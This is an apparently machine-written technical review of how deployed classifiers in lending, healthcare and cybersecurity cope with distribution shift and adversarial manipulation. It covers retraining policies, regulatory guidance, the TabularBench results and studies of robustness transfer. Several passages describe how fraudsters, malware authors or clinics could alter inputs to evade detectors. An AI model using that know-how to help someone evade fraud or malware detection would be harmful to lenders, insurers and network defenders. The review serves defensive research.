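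The results stayed within the limit on the other four datasets, and also on the discharge summaries when the threshold came from long documents and the test used short ones. The error rate can therefore exceed the limit once the guarantee is lost, but it does not always do so. In a separate test, the system looked for important facts missing from the summaries, and Bedi and colleagues applied thresholds set on one of five datasets to another. The average share of omissions that the system missed stayed within 15% in 19 of 20 such transfers and was 15.5% in the other. These thresholds were more cautious than those in the first test, which left a margin for shift.

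The measured error rate can also change with who judges the errors. A language model had labeled the omissions used to set the thresholds. On a set of 15 doctor–patient conversations, the system missed 3.3% of omissions by that model's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by another's. These figures are imprecise because the set is so small, but the gap between the two clinicians resembles the disagreement between radiologists about the edges of breast masses.

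The operator can then reset the threshold using labeled documents from the new setting. The guarantee for omissions requires at least 19 such documents. It holds on average across documents, so it can still fail for one group of patients. Meeting it can also require a lot of reading. On the three datasets with the longest documents, the system flagged 62% to 72% of the source sentences for review.

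### Retraining

An operator can retrain a model on a schedule, such as every month, or only after an alarm. Scheduled retraining can correct a concept shift that input monitoring missed, if recent outcomes are available, but it uses labels even when nothing has changed. Retraining only after an alarm saves labels, but the operator won't retrain if the monitor misses a shift and will retrain unnecessarily after a false alarm.

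The table compares four policies in simulations by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, in which traffic gradually changed from one kind to another. It gives each policy's gain in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, over never updating the detector. DDM and ADWIN monitor the model's errors on a few labeled connections.

| Policy | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain after a change in the inputs | 9.4 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
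| Same, with a half-and-half mix of old and new data | 8.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Retrain when DDM signals | 8.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Retrain when ADWIN signals | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Monitoring errors directly should be better in principle, but these monitors had only eight labels per period and ran on their default settings. ADWIN apparently almost never signaled. The results come from the version of the experiment that allowed identical records in both training and test data.

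**Which cases to label.** Suppose 10,000 apps arrive in a month, 1,000 of them are malicious, and the detector misses 400 of those. If analysts can label only 100 apps, a random sample would contain about ten malicious ones, including about four that the detector missed. Analysts can often find more useful examples by labeling the apps the detector is least sure about. But this leaves out malware that the detector confidently calls benign, so some of the 100 labels should still go to random apps. The random apps also give a fair estimate of the detector's accuracy, which the uncertain apps do not.

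**Forgetting.** A network retrained only on recent data may stop recognizing older attacks, which can return. The simplest protection is to mix old records into the training data. The second row of the table shows the possible downside, though the old traffic never came back in that simulation, so training on it had little value. Zha and colleagues note that companies often cannot keep old traffic because it is too large and contains private information. Their system instead holds some of the network's weights fixed and keeps the new model's internal features close to the old model's.

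Replaying old data is also risky when nobody has labeled it. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this risk for detectors that learn a computer's normal behavior and raise an alarm when something deviates from it. To replay only harmless activity, such a detector would have to distinguish it from attacks, which is the problem it is supposed to solve. If it replays an attack by mistake, it learns to treat the attack as normal. The paper's own detector replays unusual activity only if it shows no suspicious signs. On standard tests with simulated attacks, its precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was between 29% and 54% better than that of earlier systems, depending on whether an alarm covered a process, a period or the whole system. An attack that shows no suspicious signs could still get into the replayed data.

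**Feedback.** A model's decisions also shape the data used to train the next model. A lender, for example, sees repayments only from the people it approved. If a malware detector trains on its own labels and catches 60 of 100 malicious apps, the other 40 enter the next training set as benign, and the new detector learns to miss more apps like them. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite work by Kan and others in which a self-updating malware detector got worse in this way. Operators can label a few random cases by hand to get data that the model did not select.

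### Is the new model better than the old one?

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tested whether training a model on newer data improves it, as operators often assume. They simulated false alarms about shift, which triggered retraining of the detector although the traffic had not changed. The original detector had trained on 2,000 harmless and 2,000 malicious connections. The table shows how retraining changed balanced accuracy, in percentage points, compared with keeping the original detector.

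| Replacement | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 512 connections of each kind, always installed | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| Same, installed only if better on 32 labeled connections | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Trained on 2,000 of each kind, always installed | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The replacement models did worse mainly because they had less training data. A check on 32 labeled connections avoided most of the loss by rejecting nearly all of the replacements. Training each replacement on as much data as the original model also avoided it, but required 2,976 more labels each time. When the old and new models had equal amounts of data, the check had no measurable benefit on average.

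When the traffic did change, even the replacement models trained on less data improved balanced accuracy by 1.4 to 8.9 points. Increasing their training data to 2,000 records of each kind added another 0.4 to 1.7 points in the version of the experiment that kept identical records apart.

How a replacement detector processes its inputs can matter more than how much data it has. In one comparison on ToN-IoT, replacing the detector lowered balanced accuracy by 4.95 points when each new model reused the old model's input scaling, but raised it by 1.03 points when each new model calculated its own.

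Most of these results come from support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. In one harmful configuration, random forests, logistic regression and a neural network did not lose accuracy on average, so the losses may not occur in deep networks. In all 13 tests on real traffic in its original order, always installing the new model did at least as well as never updating. The case for checking a replacement is therefore strongest when it was trained on less data than the original or when the alarm may have been false.

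How much better the new model should be depends on the cost of installing it. If installation costs $\lambda_U$, each error costs $\lambda_e$, and the model will classify N more connections before the next decision, the smallest worthwhile gain in accuracy is

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_e N}$$

If installing a new model costs $5,000 and each error costs $1, the model has to be at least 0.5 percentage points more accurate over a million connections to be worth installing. The cost of training it doesn't count, because rejecting the model wouldn't recover that money. But a test on 32 labelled connections can't reliably measure a difference that small. In an earlier configuration, 23% of the replacements that passed such a test later did worse than the model they replaced.

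### What regulators require

**Medical devices in the United States.** A manufacturer that significantly changes an AI medical device usually needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer can get specified changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final December 2024 guidance on these plans for AI devices recommends that each plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a company could plan to retrain a model that reads scans on images from new scanners, and release the new version only if it reaches a stated sensitivity.

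These plans make it easier to respond to shift, but they are optional. Having one does not in itself require a manufacturer to check for shift at every hospital that uses the device. The guidance also sets no general limit on how much accuracy a device can lose before it must be changed.

The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on April 17, 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It describes ongoing monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. It also describes comparing predictions with real outcomes, and says that a persistent deviation may call for adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. These principles also apply to models that banks buy from vendors.

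Under the guidance, each bank sets its own performance thresholds and decides how often to check them. The guidance is not enforceable, and the Federal Reserve states that failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers neural networks that predict default, but not generative AI or AI agents.

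The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the other two regulators, supervises national banks. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the same day, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and announced a request for information on how banks use AI. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the agency released a framework on November 4 for examining generative AI and AI agents at banks. The framework covers monitoring and recovery from failures but adds no new requirements.

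Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. It requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. If a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs, which is the feedback problem described above. The article does not define an appropriate level of accuracy or how large a drop would count as inconsistent performance.

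The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, a group that included many medical devices when the EU adopted the Act. Software that only detects malware or intrusions will usually not count as high-risk.

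## How exposed are models in the three sectors to deliberate manipulation of their inputs?

A model's exposure to manipulation depends on who gains from its errors, what that person can change, and what they lose if an attempt fails. The table compares four cases.

| Who | Aim | Can change | Can't easily change | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant | approval or a lower rate | stated income, loan amount, card balance | age of accounts, past defaults | rejection, or prosecution for a false statement |
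| Card fraudster | a payment that goes through | amount, time, merchant | the cardholder's past spending | a blocked card |
| Malware author | a program that nobody detects | almost anything that leaves the program working | what the program has to do | some programming time |
| Clinic billing an insurer | payment of a claim | billing codes, notes, perhaps a stored image | records held elsewhere | an audit, or prosecution |

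Malware authors have the most freedom to manipulate a model's inputs and risk the least, because they can replace a detected version with another. Loan applicants make only a few attempts, under their own names. Clinics submit many claims, but an auditor can compare each one with the patient's other records.

Most experiments assume an attacker who knows more than real attackers in these sectors would. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) sets out ten scenarios, ranging from an attacker who has the model, its training data and the rules that a valid record must satisfy to one who has only similar data and doesn't know the rules. Card fraudsters are probably closer to the second attacker because labeled transactions are hard for them to get, as *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) points out.

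### Why a limit on pixels does not fit a record

Limiting the change to each pixel to ε makes sense for a scan because all pixels share one scale, any of them can change, and a tiny change leaves the diagnosis the same. A loan record has none of these properties. If ε allowed each feature to move by 5% of its range, a borrower's age could change by about three years, but a yes-or-no answer couldn't change at all.

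The size of a change is also a poor guide to its cost. Overstating income by $20,000 costs the applicant nothing unless the lender checks, while reducing a card balance by $2,000 costs $2,000. Actually paying off a debt may also make the applicant less likely to default. The correct prediction would then change too, whereas an adversarial example is supposed to alter the input without changing the correct prediction.

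The features of a record have to be consistent with one another. A loan of $10,000 at 12% a year over 36 months has a monthly payment of $332. If an attacker changes the amount to $9,000 without changing the payment to $299, the record contradicts itself. A lender that checks for such contradictions can reject the record before it reaches the model. The lender also calculates some features itself, often by methods that applicants don't know.

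The 2023 paper therefore adds the rules to the definition of an allowed change:

$$\Delta(x)=\{\delta:\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ x+\delta\in\mathcal X_\Omega\}$$

Here x is the original record, δ the change, and $\mathcal X_\Omega$ the set of records that satisfy every rule in Ω. The rules specify which features an attacker can change, the range and type of each feature, and the relations between them. For example, a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. To measure how far a record is from being valid, the researchers turn each rule into a penalty, which here is

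$$\max(0,\ \text{open accounts}-\text{total accounts})$$

A record with 12 open accounts and 10 in total has a penalty of 2, and a valid record has a penalty of 0.

This definition still assumes an original record that the attacker wants to stay close to. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) makes the same assumption for card fraud. It starts with fraudulent transactions that a logistic regression correctly detects and looks for the smallest change that would let them escape detection. *FRAUD-RLA* argues that a real fraudster has no original record and can choose the values freely. If so, tests with a small ε understate what fraudsters can do.

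### Feature space and problem space

A feature-space change alters the numbers a model receives, while a problem-space change alters the real object, such as a program or document, from which software calculates those numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) formally defines both. If z is the object and φ is the calculation, the model receives x = φ(z).

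For malware, there is a large difference between changing the numbers a detector reads and changing the program itself. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) explains that φ, the mapping from programs to those numbers, usually has no inverse and no derivative. A researcher may find a set of numbers that a detector would misclassify without knowing which program would produce them, or whether any working program could. Adding one function to a program can also change its size, byte statistics and list of imports at once.

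For a loan application, changing the model's input features is closer to changing the application itself, because many of the features are entries on a form. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* that, for this reason, feature-space attacks on their credit, phishing and intensive-care data can count as real attacks, but that this may not be true of malware.

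Researchers mostly work in feature space because altering real objects takes a lot of resources. The 2023 paper cites work by Dyrmishi and others suggesting that feature-space attacks that obey the rules can be a substitute that needs far fewer resources. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies, includes the feasibility and plausibility of attacks among the eight practical criteria it examines.

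### Five tasks and over 200 models

The broadest test across the three sectors is TabularBench, which Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, built from five public datasets:

- **Credit.** 1.2 million loans from the US company Lending Club, with 28 features and nine rules.
- **Intensive care.** 91,713 patients, with 186 features and 31 rules. The model predicts who will die.
- **Phishing.** 11,430 web addresses, half of them malicious, with 63 features and 14 rules.
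- **Botnet traffic.** 198,128 records from a Czech university's network, with 756 features and 360 rules. Fewer than 1% are malicious.
- **Malware.** 17,584 Windows programs, with 24,222 features and seven rules.

The study trained more than 200 models, using five kinds of neural network for tabular data (TabTransformer, RLN, VIME, STG and TabNet). It trained each kind with and without adversarial training, and with and without extra synthetic records from six methods. The attack first follows the model's gradient and, where that fails, runs a slower search through many combinations of changes. It could move a record by a total distance of at most 0.5 across all features.

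The table shows the share of bad loans, deaths or malicious items that each model still identified under attack, before and after adversarial training, without synthetic records.

| Model | Credit | Intensive care | Phishing | Botnet | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9% → 70.3% | 45.9% → 65.1% | 8.9% → 56.7% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 94.0% → 95.0% |
| RLN | 0.0% → 63.0% | 60.9% → 66.6% | 10.8% → 56.2% | 94.1% → 97.1% | 94.0% → 96.0% |
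| VIME | 2.4% → 10.4% | 50.3% → 52.1% | 49.5% → 69.8% | 40.8% → 94.0% | 95.0% → 92.0% |
| STG | 53.6% → 12.1% | 63.8% → 45.2% | 58.0% → 90.0% | 95.3% → 95.1% | 93.0% → 93.0% |
| TabNet | 0.4% → 0.0% | 5.3% → 58.4% | 11.0% → 91.8% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 97.0% → 99.0% |

(For STG in intensive care before adversarial training, the paper's main table gives 50.3% and its appendix 63.8%. The table above uses the appendix, because Djilani and colleagues later measured 63.6%.)

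Accuracy without an attack did not predict performance under attack. On credit, all five ordinary models identified between 66% and 70% of bad loans without an attack, but between 0% and 54% under attack.

Robustness fell with adversarial training in five of the 25 cases in Simonetto and colleagues' table, although they write that it improved in all cases. The two large falls were both for STG. Adversarial training clearly helped TabTransformer on credit, intensive care and phishing, but made no difference on botnet traffic.

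The results also show that a company could wrongly conclude its model is safe if it tests the model with an attack that ignores the rules. Such an attack produces mostly invalid records, and the benchmark counts each of these as a failed attack. Under this kind of attack, the ordinary TabTransformer still identified 69.5% of bad loans, the same share as without any attack. The ordinary TabNet identified 96.1% of botnet traffic under the attack that ignored the rules and none under the attack that followed them.

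### Robust accuracy without the false alarms

According to its appendix, TabularBench attacked only the cases that a model is meant to detect, so its "robust accuracy" is sensitivity under attack, the share of those cases that the model still identifies. The figures for unattacked data appear to be sensitivities too. For the ordinary TabTransformer on credit, the main table gives 69.5%, which is close to the 69.9% that the appendix lists as recall (another name for sensitivity), whereas the model's accuracy over all loans was 63.3%.

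For a task with few positive cases, sensitivity is more informative than overall accuracy. But sensitivity does not measure false alarms, so a model that flags every record has a robust accuracy of 100%.

The appendix gives enough information to calculate how many benign cases, such as good loans and harmless web addresses, each model flagged when it was not under attack.

| Model and task | Identified under attack | Other cases flagged, no attack |
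|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, credit | 7.9% → 70.3% | 38% → 45% |
| TabTransformer, intensive care | 45.9% → 65.1% | 18% → 20% |
| TabTransformer, phishing | 8.9% → 56.7% | 6% → 8% |
| STG, phishing | 58.0% → 90.0% | 9% → 22% |
| TabNet, phishing | 11.0% → 91.8% | 5% → 59% |
| TabNet, intensive care | 5.3% → 58.4% | 22% → 98% |

TabTransformer's gains are mostly real, since its false alarms rose only a little. TabNet's gains are not, because after adversarial training it flagged more than half of all harmless web addresses and predicted death for nearly every patient who survived.

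STG's failure on credit, by contrast, came largely from flagging too few loans. After adversarial training, it caught only 15.6% of bad loans even without an attack, but it also flagged only about 6% of good loans, down from 36%. Its AUC fell only from 0.709 to 0.679, so it still ranked loans almost as well as before. A lower alarm threshold would have caught many of the missed bad loans, though the paper doesn't show how many of them it would still have caught under attack.

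Synthetic records raise the same problem. With adversarial training and one kind of synthetic data, STG reached 81.2% robust accuracy on credit, but STG also flagged 58% of good loans. VIME's improvement with another kind was more convincing, because its robust accuracy rose from 10.4% with adversarial training alone to 66.1%, while the share of good loans it flagged rose only from 35% to 39%.

Simonetto and colleagues report that, after adversarial training, models that were more accurate on unattacked data also tended to be more robust. On credit data, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.76. Part of this correlation comes from how the two measures are calculated, since a model that flags nearly everything scores high on both and one that flags nothing scores zero on both. A fairer comparison would set each model's threshold to produce the same number of false alarms before attacking the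 models.

The credit dataset contains only loans that Lending Club approved, so it leaves out rejected applicants, who may have the strongest reason to alter an application. The researchers also split the loans at random, so they did not test whether robustness persists on later loans or another dataset.

### Why did the malware models look robust?

All five malware models kept at least 93% of their detections under attack before any adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of attacking so many features when each rule involves most of them, but they did not test this explanation.

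If they are right, valid changes may have existed that the attack failed to find. The distance limit may also have ruled out the changes that a malware author would actually make. Some features record which functions a program imports. If these are coded as 0 or 1, adding a single import moves the program a distance of 1, twice the limit, even though the change could be easy for a programmer to make. The sample may have been small too. All the malware figures are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 files.

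Detection is much worse on real disguised programs. The boosted-tree detector that Vieira and colleagues trained found only 9% of the malware in a collection of deliberately disguised files, at a false positive rate of 1%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the TabularBench result, because the detectors and their features were different. But it is the better guide to what a malware author could achieve, because the disguised files were complete programs, while the TabularBench attack only changed numbers.

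### Financial models and tabular foundation models

Baviskar (2025) ran a smaller test on a credit model in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*. Small changes to each feature lowered a neural network's AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. Adversarial training raised the AUC under attack to 0.666, recovering only about a tenth of the loss. It improved calibration much more, cutting the average gap between predicted and observed default rates under attack from 8 percentage points to 3, which was smaller than the original model's gap without an attack.

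Baviskar also reports that the attack raised the loan portfolio's expected loss by about 5%. This figure seems to come from the model's own predicted default probabilities, so it doesn't mean that more borrowers defaulted. The attack pushed each prediction away from the borrower's actual outcome. Since most borrowers repay, it mostly raised predicted risk, while an applicant who wanted a loan would try to lower it. The study is also weak evidence because it has a single author, doesn't name its dataset, and limits each feature separately without enforcing the relationships between features.

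Tabular foundation models are accurate on loan data, but they are not hard to manipulate. Djilani and colleagues attacked two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, using three of the TabularBench datasets. TabPFNv2 predates TabPFN-3, the version that did well in credit scoring. The botnet and malware datasets have more features than either model can handle. The table gives sensitivity without and with the attack. "Hardened" refers to a defense described below.

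| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0%, 52.6% | 93.3%, 56.9% | 77.6%, 63.6% |
| Random forest | 64.6%, 27.5% | 95.9%, 48.3% | 49.3%, 11.0% |
| Boosted trees | 67.9%, 10.3% | 97.4%, 16.3% | 80.4%, 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7%, 9.0% | 97.1%, 25.2% | 70.7%, 30.8% |
| TabPFNv2, hardened | 60.4%, 41.2% | 96.2%, 69.4% | 70.7%, 51.5% |
| TabICL | 59.6%, 10.2% | 96.7%, 20.2% | 75.5%, 30.5% |
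| TabICL, hardened | 60.3%, 39.6% | 97.3%, 75.6% | 76.2%, 54.7% |

The foundation models were about as vulnerable as boosted trees, which many lenders already use, and far more vulnerable than STG. Boosted trees were vulnerable even though they have no gradient for the attack to follow, because part of the attack needs only the model's outputs.

Foundation models work from a labeled table that the user supplies, so a defender can change the table instead of the model. Djilani and colleagues left the model's weights alone and replaced rows of the table with altered versions that kept their correct labels. This worked much better than ordinary adversarial training of the weights, which raised TabPFNv2's sensitivity under attack on credit data only from 9.0% to 12.0%. Overall accuracy on unattacked data fell by no more than about two percentage points on any of the three datasets, so the gain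 did not come from flagging everything.

How well the defense worked depended heavily on which attack produced the altered rows. After training on rows from a weaker attack, TabPFNv2 identified 94.7% of malicious addresses in the phishing task under that attack, but 25.9% under the stronger one. A developer who tested only against the weaker attack would have missed this drop.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) seems more favorable to these models, but it doesn't contradict Djilani and colleagues. Across 49 datasets, TabPFN scored higher than boosted trees in all nine conditions, although in one of them the difference could be due to chance. However, TabPFN was already ahead on unaltered data, by 0.854 to 0.828, and most of the other conditions appear to involve corrupted training data or transformed features, not changes to a single applicant's record within the rules.

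### Medical images

In the best-known warning about medicine, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) showed that altering an image in a way invisible to a doctor could make a classifier label a benign mole as malignant. They argued that the incentive to manipulate models would be strong once insurers used them to approve claims, because providers already chose billing codes with payment in mind. As one precaution, they discussed storing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured, so that an insurer could detect later changes.

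Later work examined attacks made without access to the target model. In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) built attacks on one network and tried them on another, using chest X-rays and images of the eye and of tissue samples. The attacks were considerably less effective when the networks had different training data, and less effective still when their designs also differed. They were more effective when both networks had been pre-trained on the same public collection of photographs. A hospital that adapts a public model may therefore be more exposed than one that trains its own from scratch on private scans.

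To carry out an attack of this kind, someone must still get the altered file into the hospital's records or the insurer's system. Anyone who can do that could often submit another patient's scan instead, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. For the intensive-care task in TabularBench, it is hard to name anyone who would gain from making a dying patient look likely to survive, so the results on that task are better read as a measure of how sensitive the models are to small changes in a record.

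### Does it matter that few attacks are on record?

A common objection to this research is that there are few documented cases of such attacks on medical or lending models. The most likely reason is that simpler fraud is available. An applicant can overstate their income, and a clinic can bill for a test it never did, without knowing anything about the model.

Real attackers also usually know less than the experiments assume, and Djilani and colleagues measured how much this matters. On credit data, TabPFNv2 identified 59.6% of bad loans without an attack, 9.2% when the attacker had the exact labeled table that the model used, and 46.0% when the attacker had only a tenth of that table. On intensive care data, having a tenth of the table was nearly as effective as having all of it, with sensitivity falling to 36.9% and 30.8% respectively. Keeping the model secret may not help much if the training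 data are public. An attack built on a different kind of network, with access to the full credit training data, was about as effective against TabPFNv2 as a direct attack.

Manipulation may also be more common than the lack of documented cases suggests. A successful manipulation leaves a valid-looking record, and if the loan later goes bad, it looks like any other default. A lender that discovers a false income will probably record it as ordinary application fraud, whether or not the applicant chose the figure to get past a model.

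In cybersecurity, malware developers already rework their programs until public scanners stop flagging them, so detectors face deliberate evasion every day.

For lenders and insurers, the objection is a good reason not to treat robust accuracy under a worst-case attack as a forecast of losses. It is also a reason to pay for verification before adversarial training. Checking income with an employer, or comparing a claim with the original scan, limits what anyone can change and also stops simple fraud. Adversarial training does not protect against a false income that differs from the true one by more than ε.

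## Does adversarial robustness learned in one domain hold in another?

The TabularBench results do not show whether a model would withstand the same attack at another hospital or lender. Adversarial training could help on new data in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A network adversarially trained on ordinary photographs and then adapted to a hospital's scans might classify unaltered scans better than a network without adversarial training, or it might still resist attacks after the adaptation. A network adversarially trained on other hospitals' scans might also resist attacks when a new hospital uses it without adapting it. Nearly all of the evidence comes from image classifiers and small changes to pixels, so it is more relevant to scans than to loan records or malware.

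### Clean accuracy after fine-tuning

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained networks with and without adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs. They adapted the networks to 12 other image datasets both by training only a new last layer, with the internal features kept fixed, and by retraining the whole network. The table gives the clean accuracy on four of the datasets and the average over all 12, first for ordinary networks and then for adversarially trained ones.

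| Target dataset | New last layer only | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs, 100 classes) | 60.1% → 81.2% | 86.2% → 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs, 10 classes) | 81.3% → 95.5% | 97.7% → 98.7% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% → 44.2% | 86.2% → 86.3% |
| Pets | 91.9% → 92.1% | 94.4% → 94.4% |
| Average of 12 | 68.5% → 73.6% | 86.6% → 87.3% |

The adversarially trained networks were more accurate after transfer even though they were worse at classifying ImageNet photographs. In one design, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after transfer from 96.1% to 97.3%.

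Most of the gain from adversarial training depends on the target dataset and how the developer adapts the network to it. The average gain is 5.2 percentage points when the developer trains only a new last layer, but 0.8 when the developer retrains the whole network, which gives much higher accuracy with or without adversarial training. When only the last layer is trained, the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the total gain, and the average over the other ten datasets is 2.7 points. Salman and colleagues also chose the limit ε used in adversarial training separately for each target. For most targets, the best ε was about a tenth of the best value for the CIFAR datasets. Training with a very small ε is almost the same as ordinary training, so a search that includes such values is unlikely to produce a network much worse than the ordinary one.

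Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, argue that the gain comes from regularization and not from robustness itself. Regularization is any constraint that keeps a model simpler than the training data alone would make it, such as a penalty on large weights. Their argument starts from a bound for a network whose last layer the developer refits on the target:

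$$\text{target loss}\;\le\;\text{source loss}+d_{\mathcal F}(P_S,P_T)$$

$\mathcal F$ is the set of feature extractors that training could produce. Each extractor has a lowest loss that any last layer could reach on the source, and another on the target. $d_{\mathcal F}$ is the largest difference between these two losses across all extractors in $\mathcal F$. Regularization removes some extractors from the set, so $d_{\mathcal F}$ can only shrink or stay the same. But the source loss may rise, because the best extractor for the source may be among those removed. Xu and colleagues prove that adversarial training also shrinks the set under certain conditions, which would explain why it can help.

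To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers looked for constraints that regularize the features without making the network robust. In one experiment, they forced the weights of the last layer to be large during training, which kept the features small. Transfer from CIFAR-10 to pictures of house numbers improved. Robustness fell because the large last layer amplified any small change in the features. The correlation between robustness and transfer was about −0.9.

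That correlation uses a relative measure of transfer, accuracy on the target minus accuracy on the source. Suppose an ordinary network scores 95% on the source and 60% on the target, and a heavily regularized one scores 90% and 60%. The second scores 5 points higher on this measure despite being no better on the target. Its lower source accuracy would probably reduce its robust accuracy too, so low source accuracy alone can produce a negative correlation. Xu and colleagues also report that simple regularization sometimes gave higher accuracy on the target than either ordinary or adversarial training.

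Blurring the ImageNet images during training, or shrinking and re-enlarging them, also improved relative transfer to CIFAR-10 while making the network less robust. This fits Salman and colleagues' finding that the best ε varied less between datasets when they shrank the images in all 12 to CIFAR size. Part of the large gain on CIFAR may therefore come from adversarial training making a network ignore fine detail, which CIFAR images don't contain. A radiologist may need such detail in a scan, and none of the 12 datasets is medical. A hospital that cares only about clean accuracy has little reason to choose an adversarially trained network without first comparing it with a well-regularized ordinary one.

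### Robustness after fine-tuning

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, tested whether a network still resists attacks after a developer adapts it using only unaltered images. They took adversarially trained networks for the two CIFAR datasets, reset the last few of their 17 blocks of layers and retrained those blocks on unaltered images. Robustness rose slightly when they retrained only the final layers, but dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. They concluded that the robustness came mainly from the features that the earlier layers compute.

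They then moved networks between datasets, keeping the features fixed and training a new last layer. The attack took 20 steps and could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels in the first four rows of the table and by up to 5 in the last two. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, or the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack.

| Features from | Target | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust ÷ clean |
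|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (no transfer) | CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 17.7% | 25% |
| Half of the CIFAR-100 classes | the same half | 65.0% | 25.2% | 39% |
| Half of the CIFAR-100 classes | the other half | 58.5% | 15.9% | 27% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 22.7% | 26% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 68.9% | 15.2% | 22% |

Networks with features from ordinary training had almost zero robust accuracy in every transfer, so some robustness clearly carried over. But much of it was lost. The transferred ImageNet features gave roughly half the robust accuracy of adversarial training directly on the targets, which reached 53.1% on CIFAR-10 and 29.5% on CIFAR-100 with the same design and the smaller limit.

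Shafahi and colleagues overstate how well robustness transferred when they write that the CIFAR-10 network kept most of the robustness of its ImageNet source. The source classified 59% of ImageNet pictures correctly without an attack and about 27% under attack, so about 46% of its correct answers survived. Only 26% of the CIFAR-10 network's correct answers did, even though CIFAR-10 is an easier task, with ten classes instead of 1,000.

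The transfer from one half of the CIFAR-100 classes to the other gives a cleaner comparison, because the photographs came from the same collection and only the classes changed. The share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack still fell from 39% to 27%. Adapting a network from photographs to hospital scans changes both the classes and the kind of image, so the loss would probably be larger.

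Fixed robust features are most useful when the target domain has few labeled images. On small subsets of CIFAR-100, they gave better clean accuracy and robustness than adversarial fine-tuning, which retrains the network on altered images from the target domain. With more images per class, adversarial fine-tuning gave more robustness, but its clean accuracy was still lower and it took about three times as much computation.

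Salman and colleagues got the highest accuracy on unaltered images by retraining the whole network, but Shafahi and colleagues found that retraining all the layers on such images can make a network lose its original robustness. They could prevent this with methods from lifelong learning, which aim to stop a network from forgetting an earlier task while learning a new one. Without such a method, a developer who downloads a robust network and retrains all of it may end up with a slightly more accurate model that has little protection against attacks, and a test on unaltered images wouldn't reveal the loss.

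### Robustness at an unseen hospital

A developer who cannot adapt the network at all has to rely on its robustness carrying over to the new domain. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues tested whether it does in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022), using five image datasets, each divided into several domains. They held out one domain, as in tests of domain generalization, trained the network on the others, and then attacked it on the held-out domain.

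The medical dataset, Camelyon17, contains small images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to tell whether an image shows a tumor. Alhamoud and colleagues trained on four hospitals and tested on the fifth. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. TerraIncognita contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras in different places. The other two, OfficeHome and VLCS, contain images of everyday objects.

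All the networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet. In adversarial training, half of the loss came from unaltered images and half from altered ones, in which each pixel value could change by up to 2 on a 0–255 scale. The researchers measured robust accuracy under the same limit with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The table compares the source domains with the unseen one.

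| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 87% → 67% |
| PACS | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 82% → 75% |
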